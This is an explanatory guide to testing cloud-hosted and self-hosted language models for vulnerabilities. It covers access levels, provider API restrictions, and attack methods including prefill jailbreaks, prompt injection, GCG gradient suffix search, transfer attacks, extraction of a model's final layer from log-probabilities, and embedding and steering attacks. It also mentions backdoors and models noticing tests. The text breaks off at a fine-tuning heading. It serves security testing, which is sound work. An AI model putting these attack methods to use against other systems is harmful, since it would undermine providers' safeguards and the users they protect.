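# Testing cloud-hosted and on-premises AI models for vulnerabilities: access and audit options

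## The two settings, the kinds of access and the weaknesses tested for

Testing an AI model for vulnerabilities means searching for inputs, or for faults in the surrounding software, that make the model misbehave or reveal information it should protect. Much of this work is called red-teaming, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a way of discovering flaws and vulnerabilities in AI systems. The models involved are mostly large language models, which take in and produce text. Their behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training.

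An organisation can use such a model in two settings. A provider runs a hosted model, and the organisation sends requests over the provider's API (application programming interface, the channel through which one program calls another) without holding the weights. With a self-hosted model, the organisation holds the weights and runs the model on infrastructure it controls, whether on its own premises or on rented machines. Self-hosting usually starts from an open-weight model, whose trained weights the developer lets others download. A closed model's developer does not release the weights.

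### From request to reply

CSET gives the example of an enterprise assistant, a language model that can read, write and send email and has access to private company data. An employee might ask it to summarise the morning's messages.

The request first reaches the application, ordinary software that the organisation wrote or bought. The application adds the organisation's standing instructions (the system prompt), fetches the emails and combines everything into one long text. A safeguard filter, which is a separate classifier, may then screen that text and can block the request before it reaches the model.

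The next component is the inference server, the software that loads the model and answers requests to it. The server splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and runs them through the weights to get a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. The server's settings control how random the picking is and the numerical precision at which the weights are stored. Reducing the precision, called quantization, saves memory and can change the model's behaviour. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the memory needed to load Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B at 810 gigabytes or more in 16-bit precision and about half that in 8-bit.

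The finished reply may go through a second filter before it reaches the application, which shows it to the employee or acts on it, for instance by sending an email.

A tester who sees only the final output of this chain has trouble telling which layer produced it. A refusal may come from the model itself or from a filter that blocked the question before it reached the model. Solaiman and colleagues warn that an interface can hide such layers from users, and that content filters can skew their impression of the underlying model.

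### Who controls each layer

The same chain exists in every deployment, but different parties run its parts. The table sets out five common arrangements.

| Arrangement | Application | Safeguard filters | Inference server | Weights | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model on its developer's API | Customer | Developer; customer can add its own | Developer | Developer | Developer or its cloud supplier |
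| Closed model sold through a cloud marketplace | Customer | Developer or cloud company; customer can configure some | Developer or cloud company, depending on the product | Out of the customer's reach | Usually the cloud company |
| Open-weight model served by a third party | Customer | Host, if it runs any; customer can add its own | Host | Host runs its own copy; anyone may download the release | Host or its cloud supplier |
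| Open weights on own or rented machines | Organisation | Organisation, if it adds any | Organisation | Organisation | Organisation, or a landlord who rents them out |
| Closed model on the customer's site, weights sealed | Customer | Vendor; customer can add its own | Vendor | Closed to the customer | On the customer's site; customer or vendor runs them |

A model bought through a cloud marketplace may be run by a different company even when it looks the same to the customer as the developer's API. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* compares two ways of buying its Claude models through Amazon Web Services (AWS). In the product of the same name, Anthropic operates the inference software and processes the data, while AWS handles login and billing. In Amazon Bedrock, AWS operates the software, processes the data and sets the rate limits. New features usually reach the Anthropic-run product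 on the day they reach Anthropic's own API, whereas Bedrock has its own release schedule. A tester therefore needs to know which product the organisation bought before asking anyone for permission or logs. Bedrock also has a filter layer called Guardrails, which customers configure. Skaylink, a consultancy that sets up such systems, applies it to every request.

When a third party serves an open-weight model, the customer could download the same weights but does not control the copy that processes its requests. The host chooses the server software and numerical precision. Solaiman and colleagues call this external or managed hosting, and they separate dedicated deployments, where the customer has infrastructure to itself, from serverless ones, where customers share it.

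Self-hosting gives the organisation access to every layer of the system, but it must pay for the hardware. Solaiman and colleagues estimated that, at early-2025 prices, the graphics processors alone for Llama 3.1 405B would cost $200,000 or more in 8-bit precision and $300,000 in 16-bit. The organisation can keep the same version for as long as it likes and alter it freely, but it loses the provider's monitoring, and the model has no filter in front of it unless someone installs one.

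### Closed models on the customer's own site

Closed models used to be available only remotely. In 2025, Solaiman and colleagues wrote that GPT-4 was impossible to host locally because its weights were closed. Vendors have since found ways to run a closed model on a customer's site without giving the customer access to the weights.

Google sells one such arrangement for its Gemini models. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, the customer buys and maintains a server of a type Google has certified, and Google supplies and manages the software. The model runs inside confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor shields even from the server's administrator. The customer's programs reach the model through a chat interface on the local network. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* presents this setup as protection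 for the model weights as well as the customer's prompts. Google Cloud also warns that if the server loses its connection to Google for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the virtual machines shut down until the connection returns.

AWS began offering Claude inside customers' data centres in December 2026, through a service called AI Factories. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) explains that the customer provides space and power, AWS installs and operates the equipment, and requests go through the same Bedrock APIs as in the public cloud. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models are coming to the service too, and that management still runs through a parent AWS region. Customers control the building and the data they send in, but AWS runs the machines and the model service,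 so Wheatley's description of these as environments that customers control, in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (2026), is only partly accurate.

The filters can also run on site. HeadTopics' *AWSがAnthropicやOpenAIのAIモデルをオンプレミスで提供開始*, a repost of a report by the Japanese outlet GIGAZINE, describes an Anthropic diagram that shows automated safety checks inside the customer's data centre. This account is second-hand, and the customer may not be able to inspect the checks even if they run on site.

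The technical problem behind sealing is mutual distrust. In NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, the chip maker describes a model owner who fears theft of the weights, an infrastructure operator who fears malicious code, and a data owner who fears that either of the other two will read its data. The design in NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* answers this in steps:

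1. The model provider encrypts the weights and writes a policy stating which software and hardware may open them.
2. When the customer's machine starts, its hardware takes a cryptographic fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs the result. This signed proof is an attestation.
3. A key service compares the attestation with the policy and releases the decryption key only if they match.
4. The weights become readable inside the protected memory and nowhere else.

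An open standard from OPAQUE works similarly. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) reports that the standard ties each proof to a single-use challenge and checks that the proof is fresh. The article also notes a serious limitation: a valid signature looks the same whether the signing key is still in the hardware or an attacker has extracted it.

A security tester mainly needs to know what the customer can still do. NVIDIA lets the customer control what goes into the model, where the output goes and what gets logged, but denies access to the unencrypted weights, the keys and the model's internals. *Confidential Inference Paper*, a design document on Anthropic's website, adds that the protected environment disables debugging features such as breakpoints and traces, so nobody can watch or alter the calculation as it runs.

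Where a model runs does not determine how much access a tester has to it. A tester on site with a sealed server may see no more of the model than a remote customer does. If the weights are open, a tester can load them onto a rented cloud machine and read and change all of them. Location does determine other things, such as where prompts are sent and who can shut the model down.

### Four kinds of access

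The usual terms for access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adapted them to AI and added a category for information about the model.

With black-box access, the tester can only send inputs and read outputs. For example, a tester might reword a refused request twenty times and read each answer.

Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, commonly through an API that returns log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to tokens. If the model refuses two versions of a request, the log-probabilities can show which version brought it closer to agreeing, so the tester knows which one to develop further.

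White-box access lets the tester read and change the model's weights. It also includes the activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes on the way to an answer) and the gradients, which measure how a small change in the input or the weights would change the output. With gradients, a tester can calculate which extra tokens are likely to turn a refusal into compliance instead of guessing. Casper and colleagues also count fine-tuning, meaning further training of the finished model, as white-box access. A provider that offers limited fine-tuning over its API without revealing the weights gives something closer to grey-box access.

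Outside-the-box access gives a tester information about the model, such as its training data, code, documentation and internal test results. If the developer's own tests show that the model refuses less reliably in one language, an outside tester who has read the results can start with that language. On its own, this access does not let the tester query the model, but it can be combined with any of the other kinds. A tester who has the weights may still lack this information, because a developer can publish a model for download and keep the training data private.

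A customer of a closed model normally starts with black-box access, whether the model runs at the developer, in a cloud marketplace or on a sealed server on site, and the provider decides how much grey-box access to add. An organisation that hosts open weights itself has white-box access from the start. A customer of a third-party host has black-box or grey-box access to the running service and white-box access to any copy of the weights it downloads. Findings from the downloaded copy apply to the service only to the extent that the service matches that copy. Casper and colleagues conclude that properly interpreting an audit result requires knowing what access the auditors had.

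### What testers look for

Testers normally begin with a threat model. CSET uses the term for a description of the system, its relevant vulnerabilities and the contexts in which they might arise, including the people involved. A chatbot that gives the public false legal information needs different tests from an email assistant under attack by someone who wants the company's accounts. Six kinds of weakness recur:

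- A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its training or its filters should have prevented. The attacker might wrap a forbidden request in a piece of fiction, for example.
- Prompt injection plants instructions in material that the model reads while doing its job. In CSET's email example, the assistant follows hidden instructions, looks up company data and sends it to the attacker.
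- Data leakage is the disclosure of information that the system should keep to itself, such as personal details from the training data or another customer's documents.
- A backdoor is a behaviour that somebody has planted in the model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Without the trigger, the model can pass every ordinary test.
- Hidden behaviours are a wider class: abilities or tendencies that normal use does not bring out, whether or not anyone put them there on purpose. Casper and colleagues discuss harmful dormant capabilities that fine-tuning can reveal.
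- Flaws in serving software are conventional bugs in the inference server or the programs around it, for instance one that lets a specially built request run code on the machine. NVIDIA lists vulnerable inference code among the threats that sealing the weights does not remove.

These weaknesses are in different layers, so they need different repairs. Replacing the model would remove a backdoor in its weights but would not fix a bug in the inference server.

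Testers usually measure attacks on a model's behaviour by the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the behaviour they were looking for. A judge, which is a program or a second model, decides whether each attempt succeeded.

Two attack success rates are comparable only when the attacks, the number of tries and the judge are the same. The rate depends heavily on what counts as one attempt. If a tester sends 200 attack prompts once each and 14 succeed, the rate is 7%. A second tester might send each prompt ten times and count it as successful if any try gets through. If each try has an independent 7% chance, the expected rate is 1 − (1 − 0.07)^10, or about 52%, for the same model and prompts. A judge that mistakes refusals for compliance also raises the rate, and one that misses disguised compliance lowers it.

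## What a provider's API lets a tester send and see

A tester of a hosted model must use the provider's request format. Each request contains a system prompt, the conversation so far and a few settings, and the reply includes any extra information the provider chooses to return. Several settings that testers used in early 2025 now cause errors.

The table is current as of November 2026. The Claude column mainly follows Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, which covers two models Anthropic released on November 9. The OpenAI shutdown dates come from *Deprecations*, OpenAI's running list of models and features it is shutting down. "Reported" marks behaviour that developers described on OpenAI's user forum but OpenAI has not confirmed there.

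| Control | What it lets a tester do | Claude Fable 5.2 | OpenAI's reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Set standing instructions | Yes | Yes, as a developer message |
| Message roles | Mark who is speaking | User, model and system, including system messages mid-conversation | User, model and developer |
| Prefill | Write the start of the model's reply | Error | No |
| Raw text completion | Send plain text for the model to continue | No | No; older completion models had closing dates of September 28 and October 23, 2026 |
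| Sampling parameters | Control how random the reply is | Anthropic tells customers to omit them; some values return an error | Reported to work on GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 |
| Log-probabilities | See how likely each token was | No | Refused in general; reported to work in part on GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 |
| Visible reasoning | Read how the model reached its answer | Hidden by default; summary on request | Raw reasoning hidden; summary on request |
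| Editing earlier turns | Change the history and continue | Error if later reasoning blocks stay in the request | Customer can supply its own history |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further | No | Existing active customers only, until January 6, 2027 |

According to Google's 2025 documentation, its Gemini models had fewer restrictions on some of these points. Developers could set system instructions and temperature, request summaries of the reasoning, and get log-probabilities from certain models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for businesses. Vertex AI also offered fine-tuning, which the simpler Gemini API stopped offering in May 2025 when it lost its last tunable model. Controls change between model releases, so a tester should check them for the exact Gemini version in use.

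A program can do part of this checking for Claude. The API's list of models has included each model's capabilities since March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026).

### Instructions, roles and the start of the reply

The system prompt lets a tester reproduce the conditions of the real application. To test for leakage, the tester can put a made-up password in the system prompt and try to get the model to reveal it. Message roles matter most for prompt injection. The attacker's text comes from a low-authority source, such as a fetched document, and the tester checks whether the model obeys it as if the operator had written it.

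Since Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, Claude's API has let a request include a system message partway through a conversation. In one example, Anthropic uses such a message to tell the model that the workspace is now read-only. A tester could send the same message to a coding agent and check whether text in a document it reads later can get it to write a file anyway.

Prefill lets the tester write the opening words of the model's reply. Anthropic's *Messages* gives the example of a multiple-choice question about the Greek name for the sun. The customer starts the model's turn with "The best answer is (", which all but forces the model to continue with a letter and makes the reply easy for a judge to score. Prefill can also be used as an attack. If the tester supplies a few words of agreement, the model may carry on with a request it would otherwise have refused. This makes prefill an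 easy way to find shallow safeguards, which work only when the model chooses its own first words.

Anthropic dropped support for prefill with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It says Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the later Opus, Fable and Mythos models up to mid-2026 also reject prefill, and suggests structured outputs or system prompt instructions instead. These can control formatting, but they don't reproduce a prefill attack, because a model instructed to begin with certain words can still refuse.

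Fable 5.2 also rejects requests that force the model to call a particular tool. A tester who wants to see what an agent would enter in a payment form must now ask for the call in the prompt and count the runs in which the model doesn't make it.

In raw text completion, the model receives plain text, without the markers that separate one speaker from another, and continues it. This suits tests for memorised training data, in which the tester supplies the opening of a document and checks whether the model reproduces the rest. It can also show how a model behaves outside its usual role as an assistant. OpenAI scheduled three of its completion models (gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, babbage-002 and davinci-002) to shut down on September 28, 2026, and the completion versions of GPT-4 to follow on October 23. Anthropic removed its long-deprecated Text Completions interface from its Python software kit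 in August 2026.

### Sampling parameters and log-probabilities

At each step the model gives every possible next token a score, z. The server turns the scores into probabilities with the formula p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T), where T is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top-scoring tokens. A second setting, top_p, excludes the least likely tokens. AWS's *Request and Response* explains that the server adds up the probabilities from the most likely token downwards and stops at the chosen total.

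Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model has a 98% chance of opening with a token that begins a refusal and a 2% chance of opening with one that begins a harmful answer. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the odds of a refusal, from 49 to 1 to 2,401 to 1, so the chance of the harmful opening falls to 0.04%. At a temperature near zero, the tester almost always sees the refusal. Low temperatures are therefore useful for repeating a known result, and higher ones for finding rare failures.

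Anthropic has restricted these settings in stages:

- In May 2025 it lowered the default top_p from 0.999 to 0.99, which removes more of the least likely tokens. Customers could change it back.
- In August 2025 Claude Opus 4.1 stopped accepting temperature and top_p in the same request.
- From Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, non-default values of temperature, top_p or top_k (a limit on how many tokens stay in the running) returned an error. Sonnet 5 followed in June.

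In its release notes, Anthropic says the May 2025 change was meant to improve answers and reduce tool errors, but it gives no reason for the later restrictions. Without the settings, a tester has to send the same prompt many times. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 2% of replies, the tester needs 149 tries. To check whether a repair worked, the tester has to compare the failure rates before and after it, because there is no single most likely answer to look up.

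With log-probabilities, the tester could avoid much of this work. In the same example, the tester would see from one request that the harmful opening has a log-probability of about −3.9, or a probability of 2%. The tester could then compare that number across wordings of the prompt.

OpenAI used to return log-probabilities on its main chat models. A developer on its forum had used them with GPT-4o to estimate confidence in answers, but found that they no longer worked with GPT-5 mini (*Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*). Another user replied that they had been missing from reasoning models since OpenAI's first, o1-preview. The usual error message is "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models."

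In practice the refusal has been inconsistent. Developers in a second thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, got log-probabilities for the chosen token from GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.3-codex and 5.4. When one of them also asked for the two or more most likely alternatives, every model except GPT-5.1 returned a server error. Another developer later got the alternatives from GPT-5.4 but not from its mini version. The models in this thread also accepted a temperature setting, but one developer there suspected that the server might be ignoring it. A tester can check by sending the same prompt many times at two temperatures and comparing how much the replies vary.

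Even where an API returns log-probabilities, they are less informative for a model that reasons before answering. The probabilities in the visible answer depend on the reasoning the model produced in that run, so they could differ in another run. OpenAI's older models without a reasoning stage avoid this problem, but OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions on January 14, 2027.

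### What output scores revealed about the model

Providers had reason to worry about exposing scores, because Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used them to work out part of the internals of closed models (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024).

The method relies on the model's last calculation. Just before choosing a token, the model holds its current state as a list of h numbers, where h is its hidden width. It multiplies that list by a fixed matrix W to get one score for each token in its vocabulary:

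z = W g

Here g is the hidden state, h is its width, and z is the full list of scores. If a vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and h is 2,048, z has 100,000 entries but is always a combination of the 2,048 columns of W, so all possible score lists lie in a subspace of at most 2,048 dimensions. With a width of 2 and a vocabulary of three tokens, every score list would lie on one plane in three-dimensional space.

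An outsider can find the hidden width h by collecting the score lists for more than h different prompts and making each list a column of a matrix. The matrix's rank, which is its number of independent directions, equals h. A standard technique called singular value decomposition reveals the rank, because the first h singular values are large and the rest are close to zero. The same calculation recovers W, up to an unknown change of coordinates. Log-probabilities work almost as well as raw scores, because the two differ only by one constant per prompt, which adds at most one to the matrix's rank.

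OpenAI's API returned only the log-probabilities of the top few tokens, not the full list of scores, but it also let customers add a bias to chosen tokens. The researchers combined these two features to reconstruct the remaining scores. For less than $20, they recovered the final matrix of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also determined the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after the researchers informed them.

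The attack exposed only one layer, far less than a working copy of a model, but it showed that a feature built for debugging could reveal a trade secret. It is unclear whether the attack also led to the later refusals on reasoning models, since OpenAI's error message doesn't include a reason.

### Reasoning that stays hidden

Recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and this text can show why a model acted as it did when the final answer does not. If an email assistant fails to carry out an injected instruction to forward a contract, it may have detected the attack, or it may have lacked the attacker's address. In the second case the assistant is still vulnerable, and only the reasoning would show this. Testers also read the reasoning for signs that a model has detected that it is being tested.

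Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, returned its full reasoning. The Claude 4 models replaced it with a summary and put the full text in an encrypted field, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). Since Claude Opus 4.7, the default has been to return no readable reasoning. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* explains that customers can still request a summary by changing a display setting. A tester who doesn't change it will get empty reasoning fields, and even a summary can leave out important parts of the reasoning.

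Customers can also no longer turn reasoning off on some models. On Claude Opus 5, they can turn it off at the lower and middle levels of effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 always reason. A tester can compare these two models at low and high effort, but cannot turn reasoning off to see whether reasoning makes an attack more or less likely to succeed.

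### The rule against changing earlier turns

The newest restriction concerns the encrypted reasoning. Anthropic calls each piece of it a thinking block, and the customer's program normally sends the blocks back with every new message so that the model can build on its earlier reasoning. The rule works as follows:

1. The model produces a reasoning block, and the API attaches a signature to it.
2. The customer's next request includes the block, along with the system prompt, the tool definitions and the earlier messages.
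3. The API checks whether everything before the block is the same as when the model produced it.
4. If anything has changed, Fable 5.2 returns an error. A customer can choose a different setting, under which the API deletes the affected block and all later ones and then runs the request.

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains the rule as protection against distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. Anthropic forbids this without permission. The company describes editing earlier turns as a common technique in large campaigns that use thousands of fake accounts to copy Claude's reasoning. It introduced the rule on Claude Fable 5.1 for accounts created on or after August 31, 2026, because it saw the most abuse among new accounts, though it gives no figures. On Fable 5.2, the rule applies to every account. Anthropic acknowledges that editing earlier turns also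 has legitimate uses.

Testing is one of them. Many experiments change one thing in a conversation and hold the rest constant, which is exactly the kind of edit the check detects. The consequences depend on the design of the test:

| Test design | Result on Fable 5.2 if reasoning blocks stay in | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Change the system prompt or tools, then replay the later turns | Error | Announce the change in a new system message |
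| Swap an earlier document for a poisoned one and keep what followed | Error | Put the poisoned document in the newest turn |
| Delete an exchange from the middle to see whether it caused a later failure | Error | Replay the conversation with all reasoning blocks removed |
| Return to an earlier turn, discard everything after it and try another message | Runs normally | No change needed |
| Replay a stored conversation from an unlinked account | Runs without the reasoning | Use the original account or a linked one |
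| Hand a conversation from Fable 5.2 to an older model | Runs without Fable's reasoning | Start both models from the same opening |

Attack programs that back up after a refusal and try another message can therefore continue as before, as long as they discard everything after the point they return to. Testers can also still send an invented conversation history, including words the model never wrote, if it contains no reasoning blocks.

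Removing the reasoning blocks lets an experiment run but changes what it measures. For example, if an agent decided at its third step to distrust a document, without that reasoning it has to reach the same conclusion again at the sixth step, and it may not. If the agent fails more often in the edited conversation than in the original, the tester can't tell whether the edit or the missing reasoning caused the difference. A fair comparison needs a control run with the same blocks removed and no other change.

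When a second account replays a conversation, the API drops the reasoning but the request still succeeds. An outside auditor working from a client's transcripts could therefore miss the loss, although accounts within the same parent organisation are linked automatically. Anthropic notes that on Fable 5.1, batch requests also lose mismatched blocks by default instead of failing. A tester can find such cases by switching on an optional report that lists every block the API removed. An accidental edit, such as an image link that returns a newer screenshot on the next request, also invalidates the reasoning that follows it.

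### The closing of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning was the deepest access that ordinary API customers had. With a small set of examples, a tester could find out how easily a model's refusals wear away, or bring out its dormant capabilities. OpenAI is closing its self-serve programme in three steps:

- On May 7, 2026, organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job lost the ability to start one.
- On July 2, 2026, the same happened to organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.
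- On January 6, 2027, the remaining customers will lose it too.

Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI closes the models they derive from. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, that happens on January 14, eight days after the last training jobs. OpenAI gives no reason in its notice, so a link to security or distillation would be a guess. The word "self-serve" suggests OpenAI may still allow private arrangements, but an independent tester can't count on one.

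OpenAI is also shutting down Evals, its service for running tests on models, on November 30, 2026. It directs users to Promptfoo, a separate testing tool.

### The same model on different clouds

Most of Claude's restrictions are the same across clouds. The rule on earlier turns applies on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as well as Anthropic's own API. A user of Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported the prefill error in a thread titled *Bug* on Google's developer forum.

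Some exceptions can affect a test. On Bedrock, Fable 5.2 accepts an older computer-use tool that it rejects everywhere else, so a test of a computer-using agent may need different code for each cloud. Since October 2026, Google Cloud has sold Claude in two forms, one run by Anthropic and one run by Google. Of the two, only the Anthropic-run form supports an optional feature, also available on Anthropic's own API, that passes a refused request to another Claude model. If a customer has turned it on, a reply may come from a model other than the one under test. The Google-run form can carry reasoning from an older Claude model into a Fable 5.2 conversation.

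The reseller OpenRouter, which passes requests to several providers through one interface, warns that enforcement of the earlier-turns rule on Fable 5.1 depends on which provider handles the request. Two runs of the same test through such a service can therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the model. The tester should choose one provider in advance, use it for every run, and record it with each result.

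## What a tester can do with the weights on local hardware

A tester who holds the weights regains the controls that providers have withdrawn. On a local machine, the tester can write the opening of the model's reply, send raw text, read the probability of every token and set any temperature. The tester can also run tests that depend on gradients, activations or changes to the model itself. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that deeper access can reduce false negatives, meaning dangerous capabilities that testers fail to find.

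Most of these tests need research software as well as the weights, because an ordinary inference server returns text and little else.

### Searching for a prompt with gradients

The best-known white-box attack is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced. It looks for a suffix, a string of tokens that makes the model comply when the tester adds it to a request the model normally refuses. The tester supplies the request, a suffix of placeholder tokens and a target, which is the opening of a compliant reply. The search then tries to minimise a loss:

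L(x) = −log p(y | x)

Here x is the whole prompt including the suffix, y is the target opening, and p(y | x) is the probability that the model would begin its reply with y. The loss is therefore the target's log-probability with the sign reversed, and at a probability of 50% it is about 0.7. Each round of the search has four steps:

1. The program runs the model on the current prompt and computes the loss.
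2. It works backwards through the model to get the gradient at every suffix position. This yields one number for each token in the vocabulary, an estimate of how the loss would change if that token took the position.
3. It shortlists the most promising tokens for each position, picks a random batch of single swaps from the shortlists and runs the model on each one to get its true loss.
4. It keeps the swap with the lowest loss and starts again.

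The gradient reduces the number of token swaps a tester has to try. With a 20-token suffix and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are 640,000 possible single swaps. Zou and colleagues used the gradient to shortlist 256 tokens per position, or 5,120 swaps, and tested 512 of them in each of 500 rounds. That is still 256,000 trial prompts for one suffix.

The search targets only the opening of the model's response, for the same reason that prefill works as an attack. Zou and colleagues made the target text repeat the user's request, because a suffix optimized only to produce the word "sure" could do so by changing the subject.

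The method succeeded on 99% of harmful requests to Vicuna-7B and 56% of those to Llama-2-7B-Chat, both open models from 2023, when it searched for a separate suffix for each request. Universal suffixes, each optimised over 25 requests at once, were tested on 100 other requests and succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 84% on Llama 2.

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) adapted GCG to prompt injection against agents in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. AgentDojo, a test environment for agents, had worked only through APIs, so they had to extend it to access a model's gradients. A plain sentence of agreement worked better as the search target than the exact tool call the attacker wants, because tool calls are long and a single wrong character breaks them. The search also produces a suffix as a list of tokens, but the attacker sends it as text, which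 the model may split into different tokens. The program therefore has to discard any candidate whose tokens change when converted to text and back.

GCG can fail without any sign that a better search would have succeeded. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a defence called SecAlign, which trains a model to ignore injected instructions. Standard GCG found no universal suffix that worked, but a variant called Checkpoint-GCG reached a 75.3% success rate on the same model with one try per prompt. Checkpoint-GCG attacks copies of the model saved at successive stages of the defensive training, using the suffix found on each copy as the starting point for the next. Developers seldom publish those copies, so the stronger test usually needs outside-the-box access as well as the weights.

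The gradient may contribute less than the method's name suggests. When Hofer and colleagues replaced the shortlist of tokens picked using the gradient with random tokens and changed nothing else, the success rate on Qwen3-4B was about 33%, compared with about 25% with gradients. On that model, most of the success seems to have come from trying many swaps and keeping the best one. A random search needs only the loss, so grey-box access would be enough if the API returned the probability of a reply the tester had chosen.

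Success rates are also lower on larger models, at least with a modest search. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports rates of 62.6% on a model with 0.5 billion parameters (individual weights), 39.9% on one with 1 billion and 4.0% on OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B. Size is only one possible explanation, because the three models come from different developers and the search used smaller batches and fewer rounds than the original. The rates also depend on how success is judged. In the same experiments, counting every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success raised the smallest model's rate from 62.6% to 93.3%.

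### Replaying an attack against a hosted model

A tester cannot compute gradients for a closed model but can still use a transfer attack. The tester searches for a suffix on one or more open models, then sends it unchanged to the closed model, which requires only black-box access.

In 2023, Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open models, and sent them to commercial services with 388 harmful requests. They counted a request as a success if any of four suffixes worked. By that measure, the attack succeeded on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5, 66.0% to PaLM 2, 46.9% to GPT-4 and 2.1% to Claude 2. The best single suffix succeeded on 34.5% of requests to GPT-4, compared with 8.0% when no suffix was added. The researchers suggested that the rates were high on OpenAI's models because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs and may have inherited some of its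 weaknesses.

Later work found transfer much less dependable. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested transfer among 13 open models and got inconsistent results. Hofer and colleagues replayed prompt injections found on Qwen3-4B against newer models. They optimised each single-task injection for a particular task, while universal injections are meant to work across many.

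| Model receiving the injection | Single-task success | Universal success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (where the search ran) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Below 2% | Below 2% |

These figures make the attack look more effective than it is, because they cover only injections that had already worked at least once on Qwen3-4B. Even so, almost none of these injections worked on the closed models, while many worked on other Qwen models. The closed models in the table date from 2025, and their successors may behave differently.

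Because of the family effect, a local search on a model from the same family is a reasonable source of attacks if the hosted service runs an open-weight model or a customised version of one. For a closed model from an unrelated developer, replaying a few attack strings takes little effort, but their failure is only weak evidence that the model is secure. A safeguard filter may have blocked the strings before they reached the model, and a search on the model itself might have found others that work.

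The string with the lowest loss is often a poor choice for a transfer attack. Zou and colleagues saw success against hosted models rise during the first half of a search and then fall, probably because the suffix had become too closely fitted to the models used to find it. *AnchorRep* (2026) describes a similar pattern across requests on a single model, Mistral-7B. Suffixes with a loss of 1.5 or more, which testers would normally discard, worked on other requests 71.3% of the time, though the sample was only 15 suffixes. A tester planning a transfer attack should therefore save strings from several points in the search.

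Researchers have found that refusals tend to go with movement along a particular direction in a model's activations. According to *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025), the suffix property most strongly linked to transfer is how far the suffix pushes the model away from that direction. A tester can measure this distance locally and send only the suffixes with the highest values.

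### Changing embeddings and activations directly

Searching through text is hard because tokens are discrete: a program can swap one for another but cannot move a small distance between them. With the weights, the tester can skip the text. The model's first operation turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a program can adjust those numbers smoothly. If e stands for the embeddings of the prompt, the program looks for a small change δ that minimises

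−log p(y | e + δ), with the size of δ at most ε

The tester supplies the prompt, the target reply and the limit ε, and gets back the model's reply under the altered embeddings and the size of the change that produced it. The same approach works on the activations of a chosen layer deeper in the network.

A simpler version needs no search. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built models with hidden behaviours and tried various ways of uncovering them, including steering vectors. To make a steering vector, they ran pairs of contrasting prompts, such as honest and dishonest answers, and took the difference between the activations at layer 40. They then added this difference to the activations at every token while the model answered a new question, and compared the steered reply with the normal one.

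The weakness of these attacks is that the altered state may not correspond to any text. PEZ, an earlier method that adjusts embeddings and then rounds them to the nearest real tokens, did not get a single exact target string out of either model in Zou and colleagues' comparison. A successful embedding attack therefore shows that the model can produce the content, but not that a user could prompt it to. A failed attack is more informative than a failed text search, because the search also covered states that no prompt could reach. Casper and colleagues make the same argument about white-box attacks generally, that a model that withstands them gives stronger grounds for confidence.

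Steering can also simply degrade the model. In *AuditBench*, the honesty vector made an automated investigator less likely to identify the hidden behaviour.

### Fine-tuning to see what comes back

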